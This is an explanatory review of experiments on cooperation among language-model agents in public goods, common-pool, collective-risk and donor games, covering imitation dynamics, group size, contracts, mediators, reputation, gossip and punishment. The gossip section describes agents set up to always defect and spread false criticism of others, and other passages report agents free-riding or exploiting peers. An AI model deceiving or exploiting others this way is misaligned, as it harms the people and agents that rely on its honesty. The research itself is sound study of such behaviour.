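Theorists call this payoff-based imitation. *Do people imitate when making decisions* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) describes earlier evidence for it in people as inconclusive. In the paper's experiment, 144 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each with four neighbours. Players who could see their neighbours' earnings tended to copy the more successful ones, especially when the difference in earnings was large. Cooperation fell from about 50% to 30% whether or not players saw the earnings.

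### The chance of switching

Simulations often use a rule from *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006). A user compares payoffs with one randomly chosen peer and copies that peer with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff)))

Here exp is the exponential function and β sets how much payoffs matter. When β is zero, the chance of copying is 50% whatever the payoffs, so strategies spread purely by luck. When β is very large, users almost always copy someone who is doing better and almost never copy someone who is doing worse.

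*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to simulate 512 users choosing AI assistants. Payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and β is set to 1, which makes imitation quite noisy. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time and a peer who is 0.1 ahead 52.5% of the time. Even a user with the highest possible payoff copies one with the lowest 27% of the time. But the simulation runs for 2,000 generations, so a slight bias toward copying more successful users can still transform the population.

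### Strategies turned into code

Willis and colleagues imagine assistants that share something like an online service, which slows down for everyone if too many use it heavily. The assistants act too quickly for their owners to approve each decision, so an owner can only choose a model and give it a general instruction.

The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies under either a collective or a selfish instruction. Each instruction had four wordings, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for the collective one, and "opportunistic" and "self-interested" for the selfish one. The model described a strategy in ordinary language and then turned it into a computer program. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) had used a similar method for the two-player prisoner's dilemma. The new experiment has 512 programs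 for each combination of model, instruction and game, 9,216 in total. The programs play without consulting the models again, so groups can be as large as 256.

Each game lasts 20 rounds, and in each round a program chooses between two actions. Its input includes how many of the others cooperated in earlier rounds, but not which ones.

- In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 point or contributes it, and the multiplier is 2.
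- In the collective-risk game, disaster strikes unless at least half the group contributes. Contributing costs a player 1 point, and avoiding the disaster is worth 2 points to everyone.
- In the common-pool resource game, each player extracts either with restraint or intensively. Intensive extraction takes twice as much.

If everyone shows restraint, the group takes half the stock each round. The amount left, R, then grows to

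R + 2R(1 − R/K)

up to a maximum of K, the most the resource can hold. Starting from a full stock, universal restraint leaves 50%, which grows back to 100%, so the group can repeat this indefinitely.

If half the group extracts intensively, the group takes 75% of the stock each round. After the first round, the remaining 25% grows to only 62.5%. After the second, the remaining 15.6% grows to about 42%. A round later the stock is at 29%, and it keeps falling towards zero. A group of four can survive one intensive extractor, because the stock then settles at about 44% of its maximum. If everyone extracts intensively, the resource is gone after one round.

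### How the models' strategies differed

To compare the programs, Willis and colleagues ran each one against every possible sequence of behaviour by three other players over seven rounds. The table shows how often the programs cooperated.

| | Public goods: collective / selfish | Collective risk: collective / selfish | Common-pool resource: collective / selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
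| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

All three models followed the instructions, though Gemini distinguished between them the least. In the resource game, however, the word "collective" led all three to write programs closer to the selfish ones than to those written under the other three collective wordings.

These averages include many histories that would rarely occur in practice, so they are a poor guide to how a group will do. Willis and colleagues therefore also had groups of programs from a single model play together and measured their welfare efficiency, where 0% is the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% is the highest.

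In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish programs did well, largely because these programs often cooperated in the first round. Groups of GPT's selfish programs scored close to zero. The most typical GPT program keeps its point in the first round and stops cooperating permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others contributed, so a group of such programs can never start cooperating.

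Gemini's advantage depended on the game and the group size. In groups of four, its programs protected the shared resource whatever the mix of instructions, but in groups of 64 even its collective programs reached only 50% efficiency. Collective programs from Claude and GPT did well at every group size. In the collective-risk game, groups did best when only about half the programs were collective, because contributions beyond the threshold are wasted.

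### Small groups and large groups

Willis and colleagues then let users imitate one another. In each generation, the simulation puts the users' programs into random groups until every program has played four games. Each user then compares payoffs with a peer and may copy that peer's model and instruction. A user who copies them gets a random program from the matching set of 512 rather than the peer's own. Each user's model also has a 0.25% chance of changing at random, as does the instruction.

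The table shows the last 100 generations, averaged over 100 runs.

| Game | Group size | Welfare efficiency | Users with a collective instruction | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 40% | Gemini, selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 11% | GPT, selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 18% | GPT, selfish (38%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 9% | GPT, selfish (80%) |
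| Common-pool resource | 4 | 91% | 56% | Gemini, collective (43%) |
| Common-pool resource | 64 | 15% | 19% | Claude, selfish (38%) |

Groups of 64 did badly in all three games. Their 23% in the collective-risk game is no less serious than their 4% in the public goods game, because a group of 64 scores 24% in the collective-risk game if nobody contributes. Scores can fall below 24% because the worst outcome is for 31 players to contribute, one too few to prevent the disaster. In the resource game, groups of 64 extracted about 2.4 times the full stock over 20 rounds, compared with about 9.6 times for groups of four.

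Small groups could do well even when most users did not choose the collective instruction. About half the users would have that instruction if payoffs had no effect on copying, and only the small groups in the resource game ended above that level. Even there, 41% of users had Gemini with the selfish instruction, which also preserves the resource in groups of four. When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4, this combination spread to 87% of users and efficiency rose to 94%, although only 12% of users still had a collective instruction.

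Large groups did worse than small ones at every value of β that they tried.

### Why does group size matter?

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups benefit from group selection, in which cooperative groups outcompete selfish ones. Within a group, a contributor always earns less than a free rider. But in the public goods game, each member of a group of four contributors earns 2 points per round, compared with 1 point in a group of four free riders. If contributors are grouped together often enough, they can earn more on average than free riders, and users will copy them.

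When groups form at random, small ones are far more likely than large ones to have a high share of collective programs. If half of all programs are collective, about 5 in 16 groups of four are at least three-quarters collective, compared with fewer than one in 20,000 groups of 64.

Lucky groupings probably don't explain the whole result. Willis and colleagues raised the number of games per generation from four to 16, which evens out luck, and the results barely changed. Players also have more influence over a small group. A contributed point returns half a point to its contributor in a group of four, but only 0.03 points in a group of 64. And many of the programs respond to the share of others who cooperated. One defector lowers that share by a third in a group of four and by less than 2% in a group of 64, so these programs hardly react to a defector in a large group.

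The multiplier was 2 at both sizes, so the public goods results can't separate the effect of more players from the effect of a weaker return on each contribution. They also don't show the group size between four and 64 at which cooperation breaks down. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that group size affects populations of language models nonlinearly, so it is risky to guess the results for sizes in between.

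Cooperative groups can outcompete others only if the population contains more than one group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied the population size but kept groups at six players. In their game, six players with 40 units each have ten rounds to put 120 units into a pool. If they fall short, they may lose everything they kept. Huynh and colleagues measured payoffs in games between five models, then applied the same imitation rule.

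Qwen3-235B usually contributed its fair share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which often made the group miss its target. In a population of six, everyone belongs to the same group, so a missed target hurts all six equally. The lowest contributor still does better than the others, so imitation favoured Qwen. When failure carried a 90% risk of losing everything, groups reached the target in 47% of games under imitation, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random.

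In a population of 30, users could also copy players from more successful groups. At moderate and high risk, imitation now favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. Qwen still won at low risk. The winners changed when payoffs had little influence on copying or when the researchers left out one of the models, so the ranking matters less than the contrast between the two populations. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel and others that found prompts evolved towards defection when individuals competed but remained prosocial when groups competed.

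### What the simulation leaves out

The agents that Willis and colleagues simulated lack most of what helps people cooperate. They can't talk or make agreements, and because the players are anonymous, they can't single out a free rider. Their programs respond to what happens in a game, but the models can't revise those programs when a strategy fails.

Imitation can also support cooperation, for example when agents can sign contracts or meet the same partner repeatedly. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, cooperation lasted over 100 generations among 50 GPT-4o agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, although its stability depended on which agents were connected and on the language of the prompts.

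The selfishness in the simulation also came from the instructions. The results show which instructions competition would reward, but not how selfishly the models would act if nobody asked them to be selfish. The simulation ignores that real users may stay with an assistant out of loyalty or because switching is a nuisance. Willis and colleagues intend it to show where imitation leads, not how long that would take.

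The first version of the paper, which Willis and colleagues posted in February 2026, reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put their own gain first. The current version covers only three models and no longer includes this claim.

### Selection or drift?

In this simulation, new programs come from fixed sets and random changes aren't biased toward any model or instruction, so a consistent trend has to come from the payoffs. In the donor game, newcomers rewrite the strategies they inherit, so a trend could also come from the rewriting.

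*Mutation Without Variation* shows how strong the bias from rewriting can be. Language models rewrote computer programs in chains of 300 successive rewrites, with no selection. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the rewrites returned to a structure that had already appeared. A standard method that changes programs at random did not converge in this way.

Pilgrim and colleagues built a simulated market to separate selection from rewriting. Each population had 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions). In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered an arithmetic problem. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, there was no penalty for wrong answers, but each token of output (roughly a word or part of one) cost 1 unit.

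When an agent went bankrupt, Claude wrote a replacement by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. Neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts had access to the payment rules, so no agent could deliberately adapt to them. In a third condition, which had no payments, the simulation removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten versions of randomly chosen prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

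| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Output costs money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the market that charged for output, prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" came to dominate. Nothing rewarded wrong answers, but accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also calculated less reliably. Users who choose agents for one quality could unintentionally change others, possibly including cooperativeness.

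In the third condition, which had no selection, accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points, about half the 57-point rise in the market that punished mistakes. The smaller rise could be due to chance, but without this condition, all 57 points would have been attributed to selection. Comparing the two markets with the third condition supports selection as a cause of three of their four changes, but not of the longer answers in the market that punished mistakes. Rewriting may also account for less of that market's rise in accuracy than the 29 points suggest, because the third condition replaced two agents per round, while that market replaced only 0.74 on average.

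A similar control would help generational experiments on cooperation only if they had enough runs, because ten runs were too few here to tell whether a 29-point rise was real.

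## Do reputation, gossip and contracts make agents cooperate?

The programs that Willis and colleagues simulated couldn't recognise one another or make agreements. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues gave agents ways around both limits. They tested four arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player, with the same models and games each time. Contracts worked best and reputation worst.

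### Six models and four dilemmas

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Every agent's instructions were to maximise its own total points. The prompts never named the game and called the actions A0, A1 and so on, which made it harder for a model to repeat a memorised answer. The models played one another in every possible combination, three times each, in four games:

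- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or contribute it, and the multiplier is 1.5.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If they name the same number, both get that many points. Otherwise the lower number counts for both, but the player who named it gets 2 points extra and the other loses 2. Each player gains by going just below the other, and this undercutting leads from 5 all the way down to 2.
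- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Sharing always costs the second player points, so a first player who expects selfishness won't invest.

With nothing added to these games, the recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free rode in about 80% of cases. An agent that has to maximise its own points in a single round is right to defect, so these results are weak evidence about how generous the models are. They do show that ordinary models now choose the selfish option as reliably as reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text that includes written-out reasoning.

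### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Under repetition, the same players keep meeting and each agent sees what happened in the last three rounds, which allows direct reciprocity. After each round there is an 80% chance of another.

Under reputation, an agent meets a randomly chosen partner each round and sees what that partner did in its last three rounds. An extended version of this record also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done before, so the agent can work out whether a defection was justified punishment.

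A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose two players face the prisoner's dilemma, and the mediator cooperates if both delegate but defects if only one does. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. Delegating is never worse than acting alone, whatever the other player does.

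A contract transfers points between players depending on their actions, and it applies only if everyone signs it. If the contract makes anyone who defects give the other player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, then all of them voted for as many proposals as they liked. The simulation offered them the proposal with the most votes, and each agent decided whether to accept it by delegating to the mediator or signing the contract.

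### When cooperation is the selfish choice

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can support cooperation between selfish players. Their theorem applies to any outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. For example, every player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Under each arrangement, players can reach the better outcome with strategies that no player would gain by abandoning at any point. Repetition and reputation work only if another round is likely enough.

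The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how likely it has to be. Suppose each player cooperates until someone defects, and then defects for good. With an 80% chance of another round, a player can expect these totals:

cooperate: 2 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.8² × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10

defect now: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 1 + … = 3 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 7

Defecting gains 1 point immediately and then loses 1 point in every later round. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating is at least as good when

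2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. The experiment's 80% is comfortably above this. Even if the punishment lasted only three rounds, a defector would lose about 1.95 points to gain 1.

The full theorem for reputation requires complete records that include the partner's earlier partners. With the experiment's three-round records, cooperation can still be an equilibrium under repetition or reputation, but it may depend on threats that a player would not want to carry out. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium under all four arrangements, because selfish agents that expect each other to defect have no reason to start cooperating. The theorem therefore can't predict what language models will do.

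### What the agents achieved

The table shows what percentage of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved. 0% means they earned what they would have if everyone had defected, and 100% means they earned what they would have if everyone had cooperated.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
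| Nothing added | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, extended record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Contracts had their biggest advantage in the public goods game. If one of three players free rides under repetition, another can respond only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the third player. A contract can penalize only the free rider. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts that agents proposed made contributing at least as good for a player as free riding, whatever the others did.

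Mediators did less well partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate when doing so would have benefited them. The agents' proposals were also weaker in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma than in the other two games.

A contract can produce cooperation and still leave a player worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone free rides, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets from full cooperation. These averages varied a lot between repetitions, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

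Contracts and mediators also depend on something outside the game to carry out what the players agreed. The simulation did this automatically, but in practice agents would need a payment system or platform they all trust, whereas repetition requires only that they meet again and remember.

Judging by their written reasoning, the agents cooperated mostly for selfish reasons. Under these arrangements, they most often justified their choices as maximising their own payoff or finding a stable strategy.

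### Selection under the new rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether cooperation would survive competition by starting with equal numbers of the six models and letting the more successful ones spread over 1,000 steps. With nothing added to the games, the more cooperative models died out and the average gain fell from 7% to 2%, much as in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection favored cooperation, and 90% to 100% of outcomes became cooperative.

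Mechanisms such as contracts let agents make defection unprofitable. A model that cooperates with cooperators and protects itself from defectors does well as copies of it become more common, while a model that depends on exploiting others runs out of agents to exploit. In the public goods game with contracts, for instance, Qwen was one of the most successful models at first but second worst by the end.

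This is encouraging, but it's an easier test than the simulation with 512 users. Selection acted on only six models, whose payoffs against one another were already fixed, so no new strategy could evolve to exploit the cooperators.

Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run this test for reputation. Their calculation requires each model's payoff against each of the others, but under reputation an agent's payoff depends on everyone its partners have met.

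### Why did reputation do so badly?

Part of the problem was that in the first round, when no agent had a record, all the models except the two versions of Gemini free rode or undercut 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Their partners in the next three rounds saw these defections. When an agent had just defected, its partner defected against it 80% to 100% of the time.

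Good behaviour did little to repair this. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. In their reasoning, they mentioned uncertainty about the other player 58% of the time but hardly ever mentioned reciprocity.

They also did worse when they were more likely to meet others again. In the prisoner's dilemma where they saw only their partner's record, they achieved 54% of the possible gain when the chance of another round was 70%, and 32% when it was 90%. A player who understood the value of a good reputation should have cooperated more as future rounds became more likely.

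Tewolde and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier experiment in which people gave more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. But in that experiment people were passing on help they had received, which doesn't require judging a stranger's record.

### Gossip

Agents in *CoopEval* could read a partner's record but couldn't comment on it. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, let agents talk about each other instead of reading records.

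Nine agents, all running on the same model, play a donor game for 36 rounds. Each round pairs a donor with a recipient, and no pair meets twice. The donor can give up 1 unit so that the recipient gets 5. Only the recipient sees the donor's choice, but the recipient then posts a message about it in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Every agent can read every message, so the messages work more like online reviews than private gossip.

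A donor that defects saves 1 unit now. If other agents refuse to help known defectors, it loses 5 units the next time it is a recipient. If a unit next round is worth γ units now, cooperation can therefore pay when

5γ ≥ 1

or γ ≥ 0.2. The agents' instructions set γ at 0.99. Without gossip nobody else learns of a defection, so a selfish agent should defect. It should also defect if it knows when the game will end, with or without gossip. Reputation is worthless in the last round, so everyone should defect then, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

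Zhu and colleagues tested all these cases. In the open-ended version, they told the agents that the game would go on indefinitely, but it stopped after 36 rounds. The table shows how often donors cooperated.

| | Open-ended, no gossip | Open-ended, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
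| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip made a large difference to every model. Zhu and colleagues class the last four as reasoning models and conclude that such models follow incentives more closely, rather than being inherently less cooperative. The reasoning models cooperated when reputation could benefit them and almost never otherwise, while GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Maverick often cooperated even when the game had a known end. This fits the idea that reasoning models become selfish in one-round games because selfishness benefits them there.

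Reasoning may have mattered less than this suggests. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the only model that played both with and without its reasoning mode, and it followed the incentives almost equally well either way. The differences in the table could therefore come from features of the models other than reasoning.

In their written reflections, donors differed on whether their choices would have later consequences. DeepSeek with reasoning wrote that saving 1 unit would give it a bad name and cost it 5 units in later rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote that nothing it did could be rewarded or punished later, overlooking the public messages. As recipients, reasoning models usually criticised defectors, while the other models tended to post neutral comments about them.

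### Can liars ruin it?

Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never posted, and the others helped it less as complaints about it accumulated. They also added two agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than this pair, because they compared the messages with their own experience and discounted the false ones.

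Agents also cooperated much less when they could only post a 1 or a 0 instead of a full message, unless the instructions explained which number meant good behaviour. Even with that explanation, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages. In a written criticism, an agent can tell others what the donor did and also what it thinks donors ought to do.

These agents did far better than those using reputation in *CoopEval*, but gossip is only one of many possible reasons. Help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up, compared with two times in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, and future rounds counted for almost as much as the present one. All nine agents ran on the same model, so cooperative models never had to deal with less cooperative ones. The agents were told that they were far-sighted and that messages about them would stay on record. In the version without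 gossip, they were told that nobody else would find out what they did, which could have encouraged defection.

*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) varied how far gossip spreads among programs that learn by trial and error, rather than language models. Each program forms opinions of others from what it sees, then averages them with its neighbours' opinions. Depending on the setting, opinions stay private, spread locally or reach everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma and a game about harvesting apples that regrow, spreading opinions encouraged cooperation, and in the apple game it also made harvesting more sustainable. But these programs earn part of their reward directly from having a good reputation, whereas language-model agents have to work out for themselves that a good reputation is worth having.

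### How models judge good and bad conduct

Gossip can only support cooperation if agents judge one another sensibly. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. Each description included the model's existing opinion of the person who needed help. The model then rated the potential helper as good or bad.

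Nearly all the models agreed that helping a good person in need was good and refusing was bad, but they disagreed about how to treat bad people. Pires and colleagues compared the models' answers with four norms from the theory of indirect reciprocity. For each norm, they simulated 100 people who used it to judge each other and who copied successful strategies.

| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Cooperation in the simulation |
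|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. The newer versions had started to recognise justified punishment, which Claude's agents in the generational donor game apparently didn't. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which also condemns people who help free riders.

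The best norm changed when people could disagree about who was good. The simulation behind the table gave everyone the same opinion of each person. When people formed their own opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's norm led to almost no cooperation, which fits the weakness Okada pointed out in justified punishment. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation but held up much better. A strict norm may therefore suit platforms with one shared rating for each agent, and a simpler norm those where agents keep their own records.

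GPT-4o's judgments were close to the simple standing norm, but it sometimes approved of people who refused to help someone good, and this was enough to keep cooperation low. Most models' ratings also varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, and even more with the kind of help described.

Pires and colleagues then tried to improve the judgments with extra instructions. Telling models that their ratings could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation pushed all the tested models towards image scoring, which is a poor choice when everyone shares the same opinions but fairly safe when they don't. Asking the models to imagine everyone following their rule had mixed effects. Llama 3.1 8B responded by rating everyone as bad, including people who helped someone good. A similar appeal worked much better in GovSim, probably because it also gave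 the sustainable limit.

Judging is harder in groups, because a player who stops contributing to a common pot punishes good and bad members alike. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out which norms can keep cooperation stable in a three-player public goods game. The most robust norms share a rule that the paper summarises as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player in good standing contributes if both other players are good, and withholds its contribution if exactly one is bad.

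The rule makes free riding unprofitable before free riders can spread. But under 12 of the 128 norms that follow it, a group can get stuck with almost everyone rated as bad and nobody contributing if too many players have lost their good reputation. Wei and colleagues found that language models became more inclined to punish when they had more social information, but did not follow the full rule.

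### Does a longer record help?

Two experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether it helps agents to know more about a partner's past. In Vallinder and Hughes's generational donor game, agents cooperated more when they saw a chain of three earlier donations than when they saw only one. In *CoopEval*, agents did slightly worse when the record also covered their partner's earlier partners, achieving 23% of the possible gain compared with 32% when it did not.

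Tewolde and colleagues also varied the number of past rounds that agents could see, though only in the prisoner's dilemma. The table again shows the share of the possible gain.

| Rounds shown | Partner's record only | Extended record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 41% | 36% |
| 4 | 42% | 41% |

Agents did best when the record covered two rounds, but did no worse with four rounds than with three. With two rounds, the extended version even did slightly better. Each setting was repeated only three times, so this is weak evidence that extra history does harm.

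The two experiments also gave agents very different amounts to read. A donor in the generational game saw at most three donations, each linked to the next. The extended record in *CoopEval* branches, because each past partner has its own past partners. One example prompt lists 14 matches, some of them more than once, though it goes back only three rounds. The donor-game models couldn't use a full history either, so the donor-game result doesn't imply that more information is always better.

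A record is useful for different things in each game. Donors in the generational game choose what percentage to give, and the late Claude strategy used the chain mainly to base its donation on what others gave. Seeing two more donations makes its estimate of what others give more reliable. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, an agent decides whether to trust one partner, and a longer history gives it more defections to worry about.

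The agents' goals and chances to learn also differed. Agents in both studies were instructed to maximise their own total, but donors also knew that the best-performing half would survive, and new donors could read the survivors' advice before writing a strategy. A population could therefore learn how to use the chain over ten generations. Agents in *CoopEval* had to interpret their records without this help.

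The models may matter too. The longer chain helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash when each played only with copies of itself. *CoopEval* mixed six models, most of them newer, and many of those defected from the start. GPT-4o was the only model in both experiments, and its cooperation declined in the donor game.

A record's contents may matter more than its length. Suppose an agent cooperates in 90% of rounds and defects by mistake in the rest. Its last three rounds will contain no defections 73% of the time, its last 20 only 12% of the time, and its last 80 almost never. A partner that reacts to any defection it can see will become less forgiving as the record gets longer, even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

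*The Memory Curse* provides more direct evidence, though it studies repeated play with the same partners rather than strangers' reputations. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. Most models hardly cooperated in the public goods and trust games when they saw no past rounds. But longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Gemma-3-12B, for example, cooperated 51% of the time in the trust game when it saw two rounds and under 10% when it saw 80.

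To separate the effect of the record's length from that of its content, the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the length of the prompt was not the main problem. The agents' earlier defection may also have been reasonable, since it makes sense to defect against a partner that has defected many times.

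Long records seemed to make agents slower to forgive. When an agent that saw 80 rounds of history played one that saw only two, the agent with the longer record cooperated less. The gap was 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout in the trust game. Both agents were in the same match, so a bad partner can't fully explain the gap.

The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds. With an 80-round record, its cooperation in the trust game rose from 35% to 100%, although all the training examples came from the public goods game. They attribute the increase to looking ahead, but 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever the record showed.

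## Does punishment protect cooperation from selfish members?

The contracts in *CoopEval* could fine free riders automatically, at no cost to other players. In the standard punishment experiment, other players must pay for each fine. Whether punishment deters free riders then depends on how much of it is needed and who is willing to pay for it.

### How much punishment is enough?

In the four-player public goods game, a player who keeps all 20 points gains 12, because each contributed point returns only 0.4 to its contributor. Suppose that each punishment point costs the punisher 1 point and takes 3 from the target. Four punishment points cancel the free rider's gain, and a fifth turns it into a loss. More generally, if a player holds back w points and the others spend p points punishing that player, holding back stops paying when

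3p > 0.6w

or p > w/5. The others have to spend a little more than 1 point for every 5 that the free rider keeps.

A single player could have good reason to do all the punishing. If the free rider responds by contributing 20 points in the next round, each of the other three players gains 8, which more than covers the 5 points the punisher spent. But the other two get the same gain without spending anything, so everyone would rather be a second-order free rider, leaving the punishing to someone else. In the last round, a selfish player has no reason to punish at all.

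The group as a whole recovers the points lost to punishment more slowly. Five punishment points remove 20 points from the group's total, 5 from the punishers and 15 from the target. A player who switches from contributing nothing to contributing everything adds 12 points per round to that total, so the group gains overall only if the switch lasts at least two rounds.

### Agents that punish and contribute less

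Bin Tareaf had language-model agents play this game with these point values in a set of experiments called SILICA. Groups of four copies of one model played ten rounds. In one version, each agent could spend up to 10 points per round punishing each of the others.

The option to punish raises contributions among people. Among the language models, it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine for which Bin Tareaf could test the difference, by as much as 10.6 points of a 20-point endowment. The more a model punished, the more its contributions tended to fall (the rank correlation was −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect reverse ordering). Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never bought any punishment, and their contributions didn't change.

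At the median across models, agents bought punishment in 97% of runs and spent 2.5 points each per round. At that rate, an average agent loses 10 points per round, 2.5 from punishing others and 7.5 from being punished. Full cooperation raises each agent's payoff by only 12 points, from 20 to 32, so this much punishment would cancel most of that gain.

Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents know how to use punishment but react to it in the opposite way to people. The correlation is consistent with this, but it doesn't show whether the agents punished free riders or contributors. It also doesn't show which came first, since agents might punish more because contributions are falling.

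Punishment also had less room to raise contributions than it does in human groups. In the human studies that Bin Tareaf used for comparison, contributions without punishment had fallen to about 15% of the endowment by the final round. Eight of the eleven language models were still contributing more than 75% in the final round without punishment, so punishment could lower their contributions much more than it could raise them. All the models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf warns that the results don't show how the strongest models would behave.

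SILICA's agents could only punish one another, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also let their agents give rewards, so SILICA's results may not apply to groups that have both options.

### Punishing the wrong players

Punishment also didn't help in a second experiment, where contributions had more room to rise. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used the same game and prices with six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in the tenth and final round. The last column shows how much more punishment an agent received, on average, for each extra token it had contributed.

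| Parameters | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

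Contributions fell slightly at every size, but in the human experiments that Teo cites, the option to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. In three of the six models, agents that contributed more were also punished more, which gives them a reason to contribute less.

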